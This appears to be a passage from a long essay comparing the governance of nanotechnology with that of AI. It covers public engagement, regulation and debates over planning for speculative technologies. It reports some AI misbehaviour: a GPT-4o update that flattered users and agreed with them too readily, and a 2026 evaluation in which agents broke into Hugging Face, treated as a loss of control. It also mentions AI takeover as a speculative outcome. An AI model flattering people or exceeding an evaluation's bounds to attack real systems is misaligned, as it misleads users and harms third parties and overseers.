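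Some of the decisions that most affect users are nonetheless made inside the company and can look purely technical. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, partly by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but trials with users had gone well and the company released it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it would in future treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. Fisher's headings would have suited the decision to train on the ratings well, because the ratings measured whether people liked an answer, not whether it was good for them.

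## What nanotechnology's record shows, and the lessons drawn for AI

Products containing nanomaterials have been on sale for more than twenty years, so the fears of 2000 can now be compared with what happened. Officials expected a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, but it never came. Protesters disrupted meetings in France, and in 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics in Mexico, but there was no mass consumer boycott, no general ban and no known large-scale health disaster. Several scholars have since offered nanotechnology as a guide for AI, though its value as a guide depends on why the public stayed calm.

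### What scholars want AI to copy

In The Conversation in October 2023, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley gave the most favourable account of nanotechnology's record. They credit its success to involving people from outside the field early, including activists, educators and policymakers, who worked with scientists and officials on partnerships, technical standards and projects at the OECD. They call AI development "much more exclusionary", because the White House had mainly consulted company chiefs and the Senate had preferred to hear technical experts. They argue that people who cannot follow the details of a technology can often understand its implications very well.

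Maynard co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he knows the history first-hand but is also partly judging his own work. The article describes broad engagement followed by useful products, but gives no example of a product that would have failed or hurt people without that engagement. The contrast with AI has also weakened since 2023. Companies and governments have now consulted thousands of people about AI, far more than sat on nanotechnology panels, though usually without giving them much more power.

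Ulnicane and colleagues looked at research on several emerging technologies and derived six lessons for AI:

- Governments should make decisions together with civil society and companies, openly and with a fair balance between them.
- The state should do more than correct market failures. It can also reduce harms, help the public take part and mediate between opposing interests.
- Policy should aim at social needs, such as dealing with climate change, and not only at growth.
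- Countries should collaborate on research instead of treating AI as a race.
- AI ethics should use the decades of existing work on the ethics of computing, and depend less on medical ethics.
- Developers should adopt responsible innovation.

The fifth lesson contains the sharpest criticism. Medical ethics concentrates on protecting patients because it can usually assume that a cure is worth finding, but nobody can assume that an AI project's goal is worthwhile. A company could test software for monitoring employees' faces with everyone's full consent, and the software might still not be worth building. Ulnicane and colleagues also warn, in discussing their first lesson, that businesses can take over a forum meant to balance them with the public, because they are better organised and funded.

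The six lessons are well-argued proposals from the literature. Ulnicane and colleagues did not compare countries that followed such advice with countries that ignored it, so their article does not show how much difference the advice makes.

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies how people talk about science, was less sure that engagement had achieved much. In *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*, Nerlich (2018) observed that the expected outcry never came "despite of (or because of)" all the early engagement, and that public awareness stayed low. She was discussing a paper by the physicist Richard Jones, who had taken part in NanoJury UK. In *Between promise, fear and disillusion*, Jones (2018) described two decades of extravagant promises and worries, followed by real achievements but also growing disillusion with technological progress. He thought that having to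 justify their funding tempted scientists to exaggerate the benefits of their research. Applied to AI, his lesson concerns developers' promises more than their consultations.

Nerlich suggested that anyone planning to consult the public about AI should first study the stories people already know about it. AI has a long history in fiction, and by 2018 she saw people dividing into enthusiasts and alarmists.

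In the World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), a Greenpeace campaigner wished that people had spent less time worrying about the "ology" and more on working out what was actually dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. A nanoparticle fixed inside a tennis racket and one in an aerosol have little in common except their size. The term "AI" is just as broad, covering both spam filters and systems that can break into computers, so a general argument about whether AI is safe could waste time in the same way.

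Maynard has become more worried about speed. According to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement*, he asked a seminar audience what happens when a technology's consequences arrive faster than people can innovate their way out of them. In April 2025 he published the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development*, a report that OpenAI's Deep Research tool wrote and he edited. It concludes that responsible innovation was not built for speed, secrecy or rivalry between countries, and is "insufficient alone". The report starts from a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, so its conclusion partly follows from its assumptions. Even so, Maynard was publishing the case for something faster and more binding only eighteen months after he had recommended nanotechnology's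 approach.

### What the official reviewers examined

The National Research Council had thirteen tasks in its regular reviews of the American programme, one of which was to evaluate whether the programme had "adequately considered" ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns.

The first committee spent little time on the ethical and social part of that task. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) has a chapter on responsible development, but most of the chapter is about toxicology, workplace safety and regulation. The committee wrote that ethical and social issues "were not a central issue for its deliberations" and that ethical considerations specific to nanotechnology had not yet come into focus. It did think officials should already be considering how to engage the public. The two social research centres had only just opened, so they had produced little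 for the committee to judge.

The committee said more about safety, though the evidence was thin. Published toxicology studies of ordinary ultrafine particles, such as soot-like carbon black, outnumbered those of engineered nanomaterials by about 100 to 1. Two research teams had put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects unlike those of carbon black. The government planned to spend $38.5 million on such research in fiscal year 2006. The campaign group Environmental Defense wanted $100 million a year, a level that federal spending reached only in the early 2010s.

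Later committees concentrated on economic questions. According to Instrument Business Outlook's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Committee Releases Triennial Review*, the 2016 review's two aims were to speed up commercialisation and to examine the facilities and workforce. In the National Academies' *A Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2020), the committee judged that the programme had performed "exceptionally well" on responsible development and had earned international recognition for it, although agencies' engagement seemed to be waning. Responsible development includes toxicology as well as social research, so the verdict does not show how well the social research had done. The committee also proposed a new vision for the programme, based on faster commercialisation and scientific leadership, which did not mention responsible development separately.

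The next review, the National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025), put federal investment between 2002 and 2022 at about $40 billion. It recommended renewing instruments, facilities and the workforce. These reviews paid little or no attention to whether social research had changed what anyone built.

### Rules that arrived late

Regulators had to decide whether a nanomaterial was a new chemical. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a chemical that is not on an official list. The law identifies chemicals by their molecular identity. Titanium dioxide nanoparticles in sunscreen have the same identity as the pigment in white paint, so they count as an existing chemical even if they behave differently in the body. The 2006 committee doubted whether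 the law could deal with nanomaterials. In 2008 the EPA confirmed that small size alone does not make a chemical new, though it treated carbon nanotubes as distinct from other forms of carbon.

The European Union had a similar gap. Its general chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007 and required companies to register any chemical they made or imported in quantities of a tonne or more a year. At first it did not require separate data on a chemical's nanoscale forms, and some nanomaterials fell below the tonnage threshold.

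| Year | Where | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | United States | The EPA invited companies to report their nanomaterials voluntarily |
| 2013 | European Union | Cosmetics makers had to notify officials of most nanomaterials before sale and mark them "nano" on the label |
| 2013 | France | Companies had to declare each year the nanomaterials they made, imported or distributed |
| 2014 | European Union | Food makers had to mark engineered nanomaterials on the label |
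| 2017 | United States | Companies had to give the EPA a one-off report on certain nanomaterials |
| 2020 | European Union | REACH required separate safety information on nanoscale forms |
| 2022 | European Union | Titanium dioxide, which contains some nanoparticles, was banned as a food additive |

The voluntary American scheme worked badly. By the end of its first year, 29 companies and associations had described 123 materials, and the EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials probably on the market were missing. The agency held its first public meeting on the subject in June 2005, and the compulsory rule came twelve years later. The rule required companies to report information they already had, but not to carry out new safety tests.

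European politicians went further. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2014 a European Parliament committee supported a moratorium on nanomaterials in food. The law passed the following year instead required companies to get authorisation before selling such food.

Toxicology's influence on these rules is fairly easy to trace. The European ban on titanium dioxide in food followed a 2021 safety review in which scientists could not rule out that it damages DNA. In 2013 the American workplace safety institute used animal studies to recommend a very low exposure limit for carbon nanotubes, although employers are not legally required to follow it.

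Early expert advice probably mattered too. In 2004 the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that nanoparticles in consumer products undergo independent safety checks and be named in the list of ingredients. The European cosmetics law, adopted in 2009, required something close to both. However, consumer and environmental groups had been pressing for the same measures, and the European Parliament was keen on them, so the requirements cannot be attributed to the academies alone.

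No known document connects any of these rules to a citizens' panel or to the American social research centres. The NanoJury jurors had asked for plain labels in 2005, but so had many other people. Social researchers could have studied the regulators. IATP, an American institute that works on food and farming policy, suggested that researchers find out whether companies' voluntary consultations with the Food and Drug Administration had led to more responsible food products. Such a study would have supplied the kind of evidence Maynard and Dudley's argument lacks.

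### After the grants ended

The two American centres received more than $23 million between 2005 and 2015, according to the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Responsible Development, Social Science, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)* (2024). In July 2024 the office, which co-ordinates the federal programme, held a workshop partly to revive its links with social scientists. It invited ten, deliberately including few nanotechnology specialists because it wanted to attract new people.

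The participants proposed putting social scientists on the panels that review grant applications, and rewriting calls for proposals to give research teams a reason to include social scientists. The National Science Foundation's failed 2001 call had neither measure, and more than two decades later people connected with the same programme were proposing both again.

The centres closed even though money for nanotechnology was still available. Federal funding fell from $1.9 billion in 2010 to about $1.5 billion in 2015, but the request for 2025 was just over $2.2 billion. After inflation, that request was roughly a fifth below the peak, but it would easily have paid for two centres costing a few million dollars a year. By 2026 the centres had no known successor within the nanotechnology programme. NanoNextNL, the Dutch consortium that had reserved a share of its budget for such work, ended in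 2016.

The researchers continued their work after the grants ended. In 2015 Arizona State University opened a School for the Future of Innovation in Society, with Guston as its founding director, and Maynard became a professor there. The co-ordination office reports that scholars have since applied what they learned from nanotechnology to synthetic biology and AI. A university school can support itself partly through teaching, so it depends less on Congress's interest in any one technology.

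### Why there was no backlash

If engagement prevented a backlash, it must have either reassured the public or changed the products. The panels were too small to have reassured many people directly, with dozens of participants in countries of many millions, and newspapers hardly covered them. They might still have affected products, but the known changes are few and modest, such as a British funder's priorities for medical research and one engineer's choice of catalyst. The technical standards that Maynard and Dudley mention are more likely to have prevented a backlash, because a standard for handling nanotubes can protect workers across a whole industry, and fewer accidents would have given the public fewer reasons to be angry.

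A second explanation is that most nanotechnology turned out to be ordinary materials science. The Congressional Research Service describes most products on the market in 2015 as "evolutionary", such as lighter car parts, stain-resistant clothing and clear sunscreen. Jones (2011) argued in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that nanotechnology was better understood as a "socio-political project" than as a new scientific field. Tim Harper, a nanotechnology consultant, recalls in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* that speakers on stage at industry conferences wanted a revolution, while the serious conversations were about components, standards and customers.

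The field's biggest successes are also no longer called nanotechnology, and few buyers think of them that way. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* gives three examples: quantum dots, tiny crystals that improve the colour of television screens; the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells; and modern computer chips.

The third explanation is that few people noticed nanotechnology. In polls by Hart Research in 2006 and 2007, about 42 per cent of Americans said they had heard nothing at all about it. Some companies preferred to avoid public attention. In 2010 a House of Lords committee criticised the food industry for being secretive about its nanotechnology research, and warned that secrecy could itself provoke the public.

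The three explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Engagement worked | Less opposition in countries that consulted more; company records of products changed because of consultation |
| The products were ordinary | Well-informed people accept coatings and screens but object to more radical products |
| Few people noticed | Opposition grows when people learn what nanotechnology is |

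Comparing countries gives little support to the first explanation. France held one of the most ambitious national debates and had some of the worst disruption. That comparison is not conclusive, because governments may consult most where they already expect trouble. Germany provides clearer evidence. In March 2006, about a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The seller withdrew it, officials later found no nanoparticles in it, and the scare faded. Germany did not hold its first consumer conference on nanotechnology until that November, so the conference cannot have kept people calm in March.

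Experiments give some support to the other two explanations. In a study of more than 1,800 Americans published by Dan Kahan and colleagues in 2009, people who received almost no information about nanotechnology held similar views whatever their general values. Those who read a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits divided, with people who favoured free markets seeing more benefit and people who worried about inequality seeing more risk. Greater awareness might therefore have produced more conflict. The particular product clearly mattered to members of the American citizens' panels, who learned much more. They continued to support a device for detecting disease but turned against brain-to-brain communication.

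From late 2020 onwards, billions of people received Covid-19 vaccines containing lipid nanoparticles, and some opponents claimed that the vaccines contained tiny robots. Reuters published a fact check saying that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines "do not use nanorobotic technology". The pandemic and compulsory vaccination made people unusually suspicious, so this reaction is a poor test of attitudes to nanotechnology. But it does suggest that the earlier calm had little to do with deep public trust in the field.

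The evidence suggests that nanotechnology met little public opposition mainly because its products were ordinary and few people knew about them, though safety research and standards helped to a lesser extent. Researchers could have tested this better by surveying the same people over several years about which products they knew of and whether they objected to them. Outsiders cannot see whether consultation ever stopped a controversial product from reaching the shops, but company records would show it.

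Public calm was also a poor measure of success. Asbestos caused little public controversy for decades while it was killing people. Advocates of early engagement wanted the public to influence research, so they would see it as a failure if people stayed quiet because they had hardly heard of nanotechnology. Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014), in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, called public engagement "necessary but insufficient" for opening up science, and acknowledged that advocates like themselves could be accused of promising too much.

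### How far the comparison goes

Low public awareness and ordinary products such as sunscreen may have protected nanotechnology from a backlash, but they are unlikely to protect AI. AI is already widely used, and many of its users have strong opinions about it. Its developers also say openly that they want to build systems more capable than people.

Governments have less financial influence over AI than they had over nanotechnology. When Congress attached social duties to nanotechnology research in 2003, it was paying for much of that research. One consulting firm estimates that corporate spending on nanotechnology worldwide did not overtake public spending until about 2010. The essay on nanotechnology and AI puts investment in AI, most of it private, at no less than ten times the US government's total spending on nanotechnology. Five companies controlled the vast majority of AI development,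 according to a 2017 European document quoted by Ulnicane and colleagues.

Private investors are also less patient than public funders. Public funding let nanotechnology researchers spend decades on work that looked nothing like the original promises, and companies could then sell the results under other names. AI companies would find it harder to drop the promise of human-level AI, because their product, a chatbot that talks like an intelligent person, also advertises that promise. The essay predicts that valuations will crash if investors stop believing in human-level AI, even if the technology remains useful.

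The difference in speed is just as large. The EPA took twelve years to get from its first public meeting to its reporting rule. Twelve years before 2026, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, hadn't been invented, so a regulator moving at the EPA's pace would be writing rules for systems that had long since disappeared.

Nanotechnology had many uses too, but each product usually had only one, so cosmetics regulators could deal with sunscreen and medical regulators with drugs. A single AI model may give medical advice, write software and draft a contract within an hour, and the regulator for each activity sees only part of what the model can do. Rules for particular uses still help, but none of these regulators is naturally responsible for the model as a whole. Scientists can also measure how many nanoparticles a worker inhales, but nobody has an equivalent unit for exposure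 to a persuasive chatbot.

These differences may partly explain why people looking for precedents tend to pass over nanotechnology. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, but also because they differed from one another. He concluded that an international structure like the nuclear one might suit AI that was very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors could monitor, and that the internet's lighter governance might be enough for AI with minimal risks.

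Choosing already popular precedents favours dramatic ones. Nanotechnology produced no treaty, no famous agency and no great disaster, so few people propose it as a model. It would have been a useful fifth case because it shows what happens when thousands of products carry modest, uncertain risks and officials mostly adapt existing laws. Many everyday uses of AI resemble nanotechnology more than nuclear weapons in this respect.

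*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, by the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, also leaves out nanotechnology, but one of its cases shows what nanotechnology's citizens' panels lacked. In 1976 Harvard and MIT scientists wanted to do genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city set up a review board, which met twice a week through the autumn, questioned the scientists and held public debates. If the board could not agree on rules acceptable to the city council, the city might ban the research completely. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines, with a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

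The scientists had to take the board seriously because the city could stop their research. No nanotechnology panel had that kind of power behind it. The city had this power because the laboratories were inside its boundaries, whereas an AI company that dislikes a city's rules can train its model somewhere else.

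## The dispute over planning for speculative technologies

The review board in Cambridge was judging experiments that scientists already knew how to do. Officials had nothing as definite to judge in molecular manufacturing, which existed only as calculations and drawings. Congress asked about it while writing the 2003 nanotechnology law, but by 2006 it had almost disappeared from official governance. Philosophers then argued over whether anyone should plan for technologies that may never exist, and the argument has since moved to AI.

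### How molecular manufacturing dropped out

The bill that the House passed in May 2003 called for the National Research Council to study whether molecular manufacturing with Drexler's machines was technically feasible and, if so, how soon it might happen. The final Act called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a fairly ordinary process that chemists had worked with for decades, in which molecules join up by themselves because their shapes fit together.

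Self-replicating nanoscale machines remained a topic in a separate study on responsible development. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* lists them among the topics that Congress wanted this study to include, along with the release of such machines into nature and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

While Congress was finishing the Act, Drexler and Smalley were arguing in print about whether an assembler could work. Smalley said a machine could not place atoms one by one, because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and would stick to whatever they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes. Smalley replied that biological machinery needs water and can make only certain materials. Neither had an experiment that could settle the matter, but Smalley had a Nobel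 Prize and had helped persuade Congress to fund the field.

*A Matter of Size* answered the question about self-assembly easily, because companies already used it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. The weakness of self-assembly is that it cannot correct mistakes. If an object has 1,000 parts and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, only about 37 per cent of the objects will be free of errors.

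The committee then went beyond its instructions and considered whether people could build complex systems from molecular parts, which was close to the House's original question. It sided with neither Drexler nor Smalley. The National Research Council reported that Drexler's case rested on accepted science, but that many of its key ideas had not been demonstrated and building the machines would require tools that did not exist. The committee compared such work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which turned out to be right, and with space elevators, which nobody has built. It concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

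The committee had less to say about the topics on the other list. The conclusions of its chapter on responsible development deal with toxicology and public involvement, and the chapter's one recommendation is for more safety research. Neither mentions self-replicating machines. The closest the conclusions come to AI is a remark that nanotechnology was converging with information technology and cognitive science.

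Safety rules would have been hard to write for machines that nobody could yet design. But in practice, officials treated a finding that the technology could not be predicted as if it meant that the technology would not happen. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States, and blamed a misreading of his book. He is hardly neutral, but the Arizona State centre's imaginary products fit his account, since none of them was an assembler.

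Officials left planning for molecular manufacturing to its supporters. The Foresight Institute published voluntary safety guidelines for developers, and stated in a later version that molecular manufacturing needed neither self-replication nor general-purpose assemblers. If that is right, developers could design systems that avoided the danger that had frightened Joy, which was a good reason for officials to discuss the subject.

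### From "if" to "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, provided a general argument for leaving such technologies out. His main subject was human enhancement, but he also mentioned molecular manufacturing and AI. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected to a pattern of reasoning that runs as follows, with the end of ageing as the example:

1. Someone imagines a technology. If people could stop ageing, they might live indefinitely.
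2. The technology would raise a moral question. If the treatment existed, withholding it might be like murder.
3. The "if" drops out. Without showing that anyone can stop ageing, the writer treats the question as one that society already faces.
4. The question now demands action. Anyone who doubts the research seems complicit in people's deaths.
5. People have limited time for ethical questions, so they neglect technologies that already exist.

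Nordmann accepts the first two steps but considers the third, which he calls "foreshortening" the conditional, a mistake. The fifth step, a separate claim about how attention works, explains why the mistake matters. Someone could agree that a writer had exaggerated the prospects of immortality and still doubt that this harmed anyone.

People drop the "if" in several ways, such as assuming that engineers can build anything the laws of physics allow, or extending a trend. Nordmann cites the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using brain signals. The rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or roughly five letters, a minute about four years later, and the minutes suggested that similar progress might bring it close to natural speech by 2020. He objected that no existing trend led from steering a device by concentration to communicating thoughts.

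The forecast was too optimistic but not absurd. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had communicated at 62 words a minute through a brain implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The implant picked up her attempts to move her mouth, so Nordmann was right that nobody was reading thoughts. But someone who had ignored the subject because of his argument would have been poorly prepared for a useful and sensitive technology.

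Nordmann also accused some writers of shifting the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that might well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating uncertainty as a reason for belief, and compared this with creationists demanding absolute proof of evolution. This example has aged worse than Nordmann's others, and the comparison was unfair because Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility.

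Some of the people Nordmann criticised were close to anticipatory governance. He faulted Wilsdon, who co-wrote *See-through Science*, for writing as though enhancement technologies were moving from science fiction to the laboratory and then the market. Arie Rip, who had helped to found constructive technology assessment, shared the worry. Grunwald quotes a 2009 complaint by Nordmann and Rip that most nanoethics was "too futuristic", focusing on devices that read thoughts and neglecting gradual changes of more ethical importance.

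Nordmann named some of the neglected technologies. Deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat tremor or depression, was already changing patients' moods. Radio tags and networked sensors were making buildings and objects "smart", and new materials might prove as important as plastics.

He contrasted this with climate change. Governments had first checked that the warming was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. Planning can therefore be judged reasonable when it starts from trends that people can already observe.

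One of his examples was the worry that nanotechnology would let doctors diagnose diseases they could not treat. He said this worry was popular partly because it flattered researchers by assuming the diagnostic tools would work. But at Arizona State, the same worry led a doctoral student to change research topics after a discussion of a device that nobody had built.

### Preparing without knowing the future

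Nordmann later went further and questioned whether responsible innovation needs any knowledge of the future. *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* gives the example of firefighters who train for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear power station. They have never faced such a crash, but aircraft have crashed and buildings have burned, so they are studying the world as it is. Nordmann calls this the future in a trivial sense. He thinks nobody can anticipate a non-trivial future, which is one that a new technology has transformed.

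Part of his reason is that people would change along with the technology. Someone who grows up with a brain implant may value privacy differently from someone alive today, so judging that future by present values is paternalistic. He also thinks that looking too hard for future breakthroughs distracts people from what already exists. He says policymakers who expected new science to transform energy failed to notice fracking, which was an old idea.

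Nordmann's argument directly challenges anticipatory governance, which he mentions by name. Guston and Sarewitz gave hurricane building codes as an example of anticipation, but people write those codes because they have seen many hurricanes. The example supports preparing for familiar dangers, which Nordmann accepts, but offers much less support for imagining a society with brain chips.

Guston had already replied to this kind of criticism in 2013, warning in a passage Nordmann quotes that an "ethical ostrich that hides from the future to focus on the present" may help to perpetuate present injustices. For example, if nobody discusses who should get an expensive implant until it is on sale, the seller will probably decide. Guston also saw thinking about the future as an exercise of freedom. Nordmann thought it limited freedom, because people who ask what a technology will bring have half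 accepted that it is coming.

Nordmann accepts imagining different worlds, provided people treat these worlds as proposals and ask whether they want them. The Arizona State centre's work partly met this condition. Its citizens' panels mostly discussed whether a product was desirable, but its scientists also estimated when engineers might overcome the technical obstacles, which treats the product as a forecast. Urueña (2022) tested Nordmann's criticisms against four kinds of anticipation and concluded that he had overlooked how varied the practice is.

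Another defence of speculation is that it can change what people notice today, even if the imagined technology never arrives. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues from the history of environmental ethics that speculation brings out neglected values and lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked.

### When a small probability is worth attention

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann's original article in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would get no ethical guidance while they could still change direction, and some of the most important ethical projects would be ruled out. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and said ethicists should put their effort where it does most to promote what is valuable, whether the problem is current, likely or remote.

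Nordmann wanted to focus limited attention on present problems. Roache accepted that attention is limited, but pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a highly unlikely outcome if it is severe enough.

Her argument relies on expected value, the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. The first would test nanoparticles already on sale and prevent about 20 deaths. The second would plan for a machine that nobody has built but that might cause a disaster killing 10 million people. This planning would reduce the chance of the disaster by a tenth.

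If *p* is the probability of the disaster without planning, planning would prevent on average *p* × 0.1 × 10,000,000 = 1,000,000*p* deaths. The two projects are equal when this number is 20, so planning is better if *p* is above 1 in 50,000.

| Probability of the disaster | Deaths prevented by planning, on average | Deaths prevented by testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | Planning |
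| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 20 | Testing |

Roache argues that planning for a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is fifty times as valuable as the testing, even though the disaster will almost certainly not happen. The argument is correct as arithmetic.

Nobody knows which row of the table applies. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but there are no past cases of an assembler going wrong. One careful person might put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, and no evidence would show which was closer, yet the choice between the projects depends entirely on that guess.

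The tenth is also a guess. People planning for a machine whose design they do not know might cut the risk by only 1 part in 10,000. Planning would then prevent 1,000*p* deaths, and would be better than testing only if the disaster had more than a 1 in 50 chance. Early planning tends to have this problem, because precautions are likely to be less useful when people know less about the technology.

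Some people who study extreme risks share these doubts. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that relying on expected value under such uncertainty is hard to justify and takes the field away from good practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. The method breaks down if extinction counts as an infinite loss, because any probability above zero then outweighs everything else. Noema's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* compares this to devoting all of humanity's technology to stopping a one-in-a-million meteor strike. The objection is fair when the loss is treated as infinite, but it is weak against Roache because a finite loss would justify only a limited effort.

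Expected value shows that a grave danger shouldn't be ignored just because it probably won't happen, but it can't determine how much to spend when the probability might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The most useful first step may then be to improve the estimate. The 2006 committee's recommendation would have done this, because an experiment could have shown whether a key part of Drexler's scheme worked. Nordmann should have had no objection, since he complained that writers on enhancement didn't first find out which capabilities were really coming.

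### The distraction argument in AI

The dispute's spread to AI can be traced through both people and citations. Jack Stilgoe, who had worked on public dialogues about nanotechnology, wrote a 2024 editorial in *Science* about existential risk, meaning that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites the editorial for the complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", so that more everyday concerns about AI are neglected.

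Several other writers have made the same argument. Jecker (2024) published a version of it in a medical ethics journal. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warn that a focus on extinction may keep people from dealing with AI's present dangers. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, also suspects self-interest and attributes AI's long record of bold predictions partly to people who exploit the turmoil around the technology.

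Unlike most of this dispute, the claim that concern about extinction distracts from bias or privacy can be tested. It must be true if attention is fixed, but alarming news about AI might also make people more interested in all its effects. Häggström, a mathematician who says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, describes two early studies. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in 2023, after open letters about extinction had made headlines, though ChatGPT's popularity could explain much of that growth. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics.

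Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published stronger evidence in 2025, from three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. These results count heavily against the claim that talk of existential risk distracts the public. They are less relevant to a regulator with twenty staff or a foundation with a fixed budget, which cannot spend the same time or money on two problems.

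The history of nanotechnology also gives reason to doubt that ignoring speculative dangers leads to faster action on existing ones. Officials stopped discussing the dangers of assemblers, yet the Environmental Protection Agency did not introduce its reporting rule for nanoparticles until 2017.

### Lazar's technological horizon

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, tries to find a middle position in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. He cites Nordmann's arguments about nanotechnology and notes that critics of AI safety repeat them. He partly agrees with the critics, because people who forecast a technology's effects often forget that those effects depend on laws, markets and users' choices.

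He thinks anticipation is most useful when a technology is advancing fast, can spread soon after its discovery, might turn out very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. He thinks AI meets all four conditions. In his view, nanotechnology was less open to influence because ethicists had little power to shape it, whereas AI developers can build safeguards into a system's design. This underrates the changes in some nanotechnology laboratories, where researchers changed a catalyst or their waste disposal after talking to a visitor.

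Lazar cites discriminatory algorithms as evidence that anticipation works. Researchers warned early that such systems would be biased, developers corrected some of them, and the harm so far has been smaller than those warnings might have led people to expect. His argument is plausible, but nobody knows how much harm there would have been without the warnings.

His main proposal is to stay within a "technological horizon", the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI systems and institutions. Within it, he would ask what dangers and opportunities would arise if AI gained a particular ability that could plausibly develop from what it can do now, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, if AI agents can shop and book travel for people, and a few large platforms own the agents, then those platforms will probably gain power. This claim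 remains conditional, which avoids the mistake at Nordmann's third step.

The harder case is what Lazar calls transformative AI, meaning systems that rapidly change almost every part of society and have abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He says that whether it lies within the horizon depends on whether it develops from systems broadly like today's and whether the rest of the world still looks much as it does now when it arrives. He expects both and puts transformative AI inside the horizon, but accepts that experts disagree.

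The condition about AI systems is easier to accept than the one about the world. If AI changes every part of society, it will probably change many parts before it is fully transformative. Plans that assume today's job market or elections could then be out of date by the time anyone needs them. A familiar design also does not guarantee familiar effects. Lazar himself points out that DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning model, resembles GPT-2 in structure, yet few people in 2019 would have predicted R1's abilities from GPT-2.

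His most cautious method, which avoids much of this difficulty, is to examine whether a company has thought through its own vision of the future. For instance, a laboratory that says it is building superintelligence should be able to explain how citizens would keep control of it. Nordmann recommended almost the same thing for nanotechnology, because a company's plans exist now and people can judge them without believing that they will succeed.

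### What is still speculative in 2026

When he wrote, Lazar thought AI agents might stall for years because they were too unreliable. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also discussed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up scientific research. In November 2026, an AI research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. Both abilities now exist, so planning for their effects no longer depends on assuming that they will arrive.

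Some loss of control has also become a present problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Preparing for another such incident is much like the firefighters' training, and Nordmann's argument is no reason to avoid it.

AI that surpasses people at everything, or that takes control of society and keeps it, is still speculative, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of either. But AI systems already exist, and researchers can test them for the abilities and behaviour that such an outcome would require. The case for paying attention is therefore considerably stronger than it was in 2006 for molecular assemblers, which existed only on paper.

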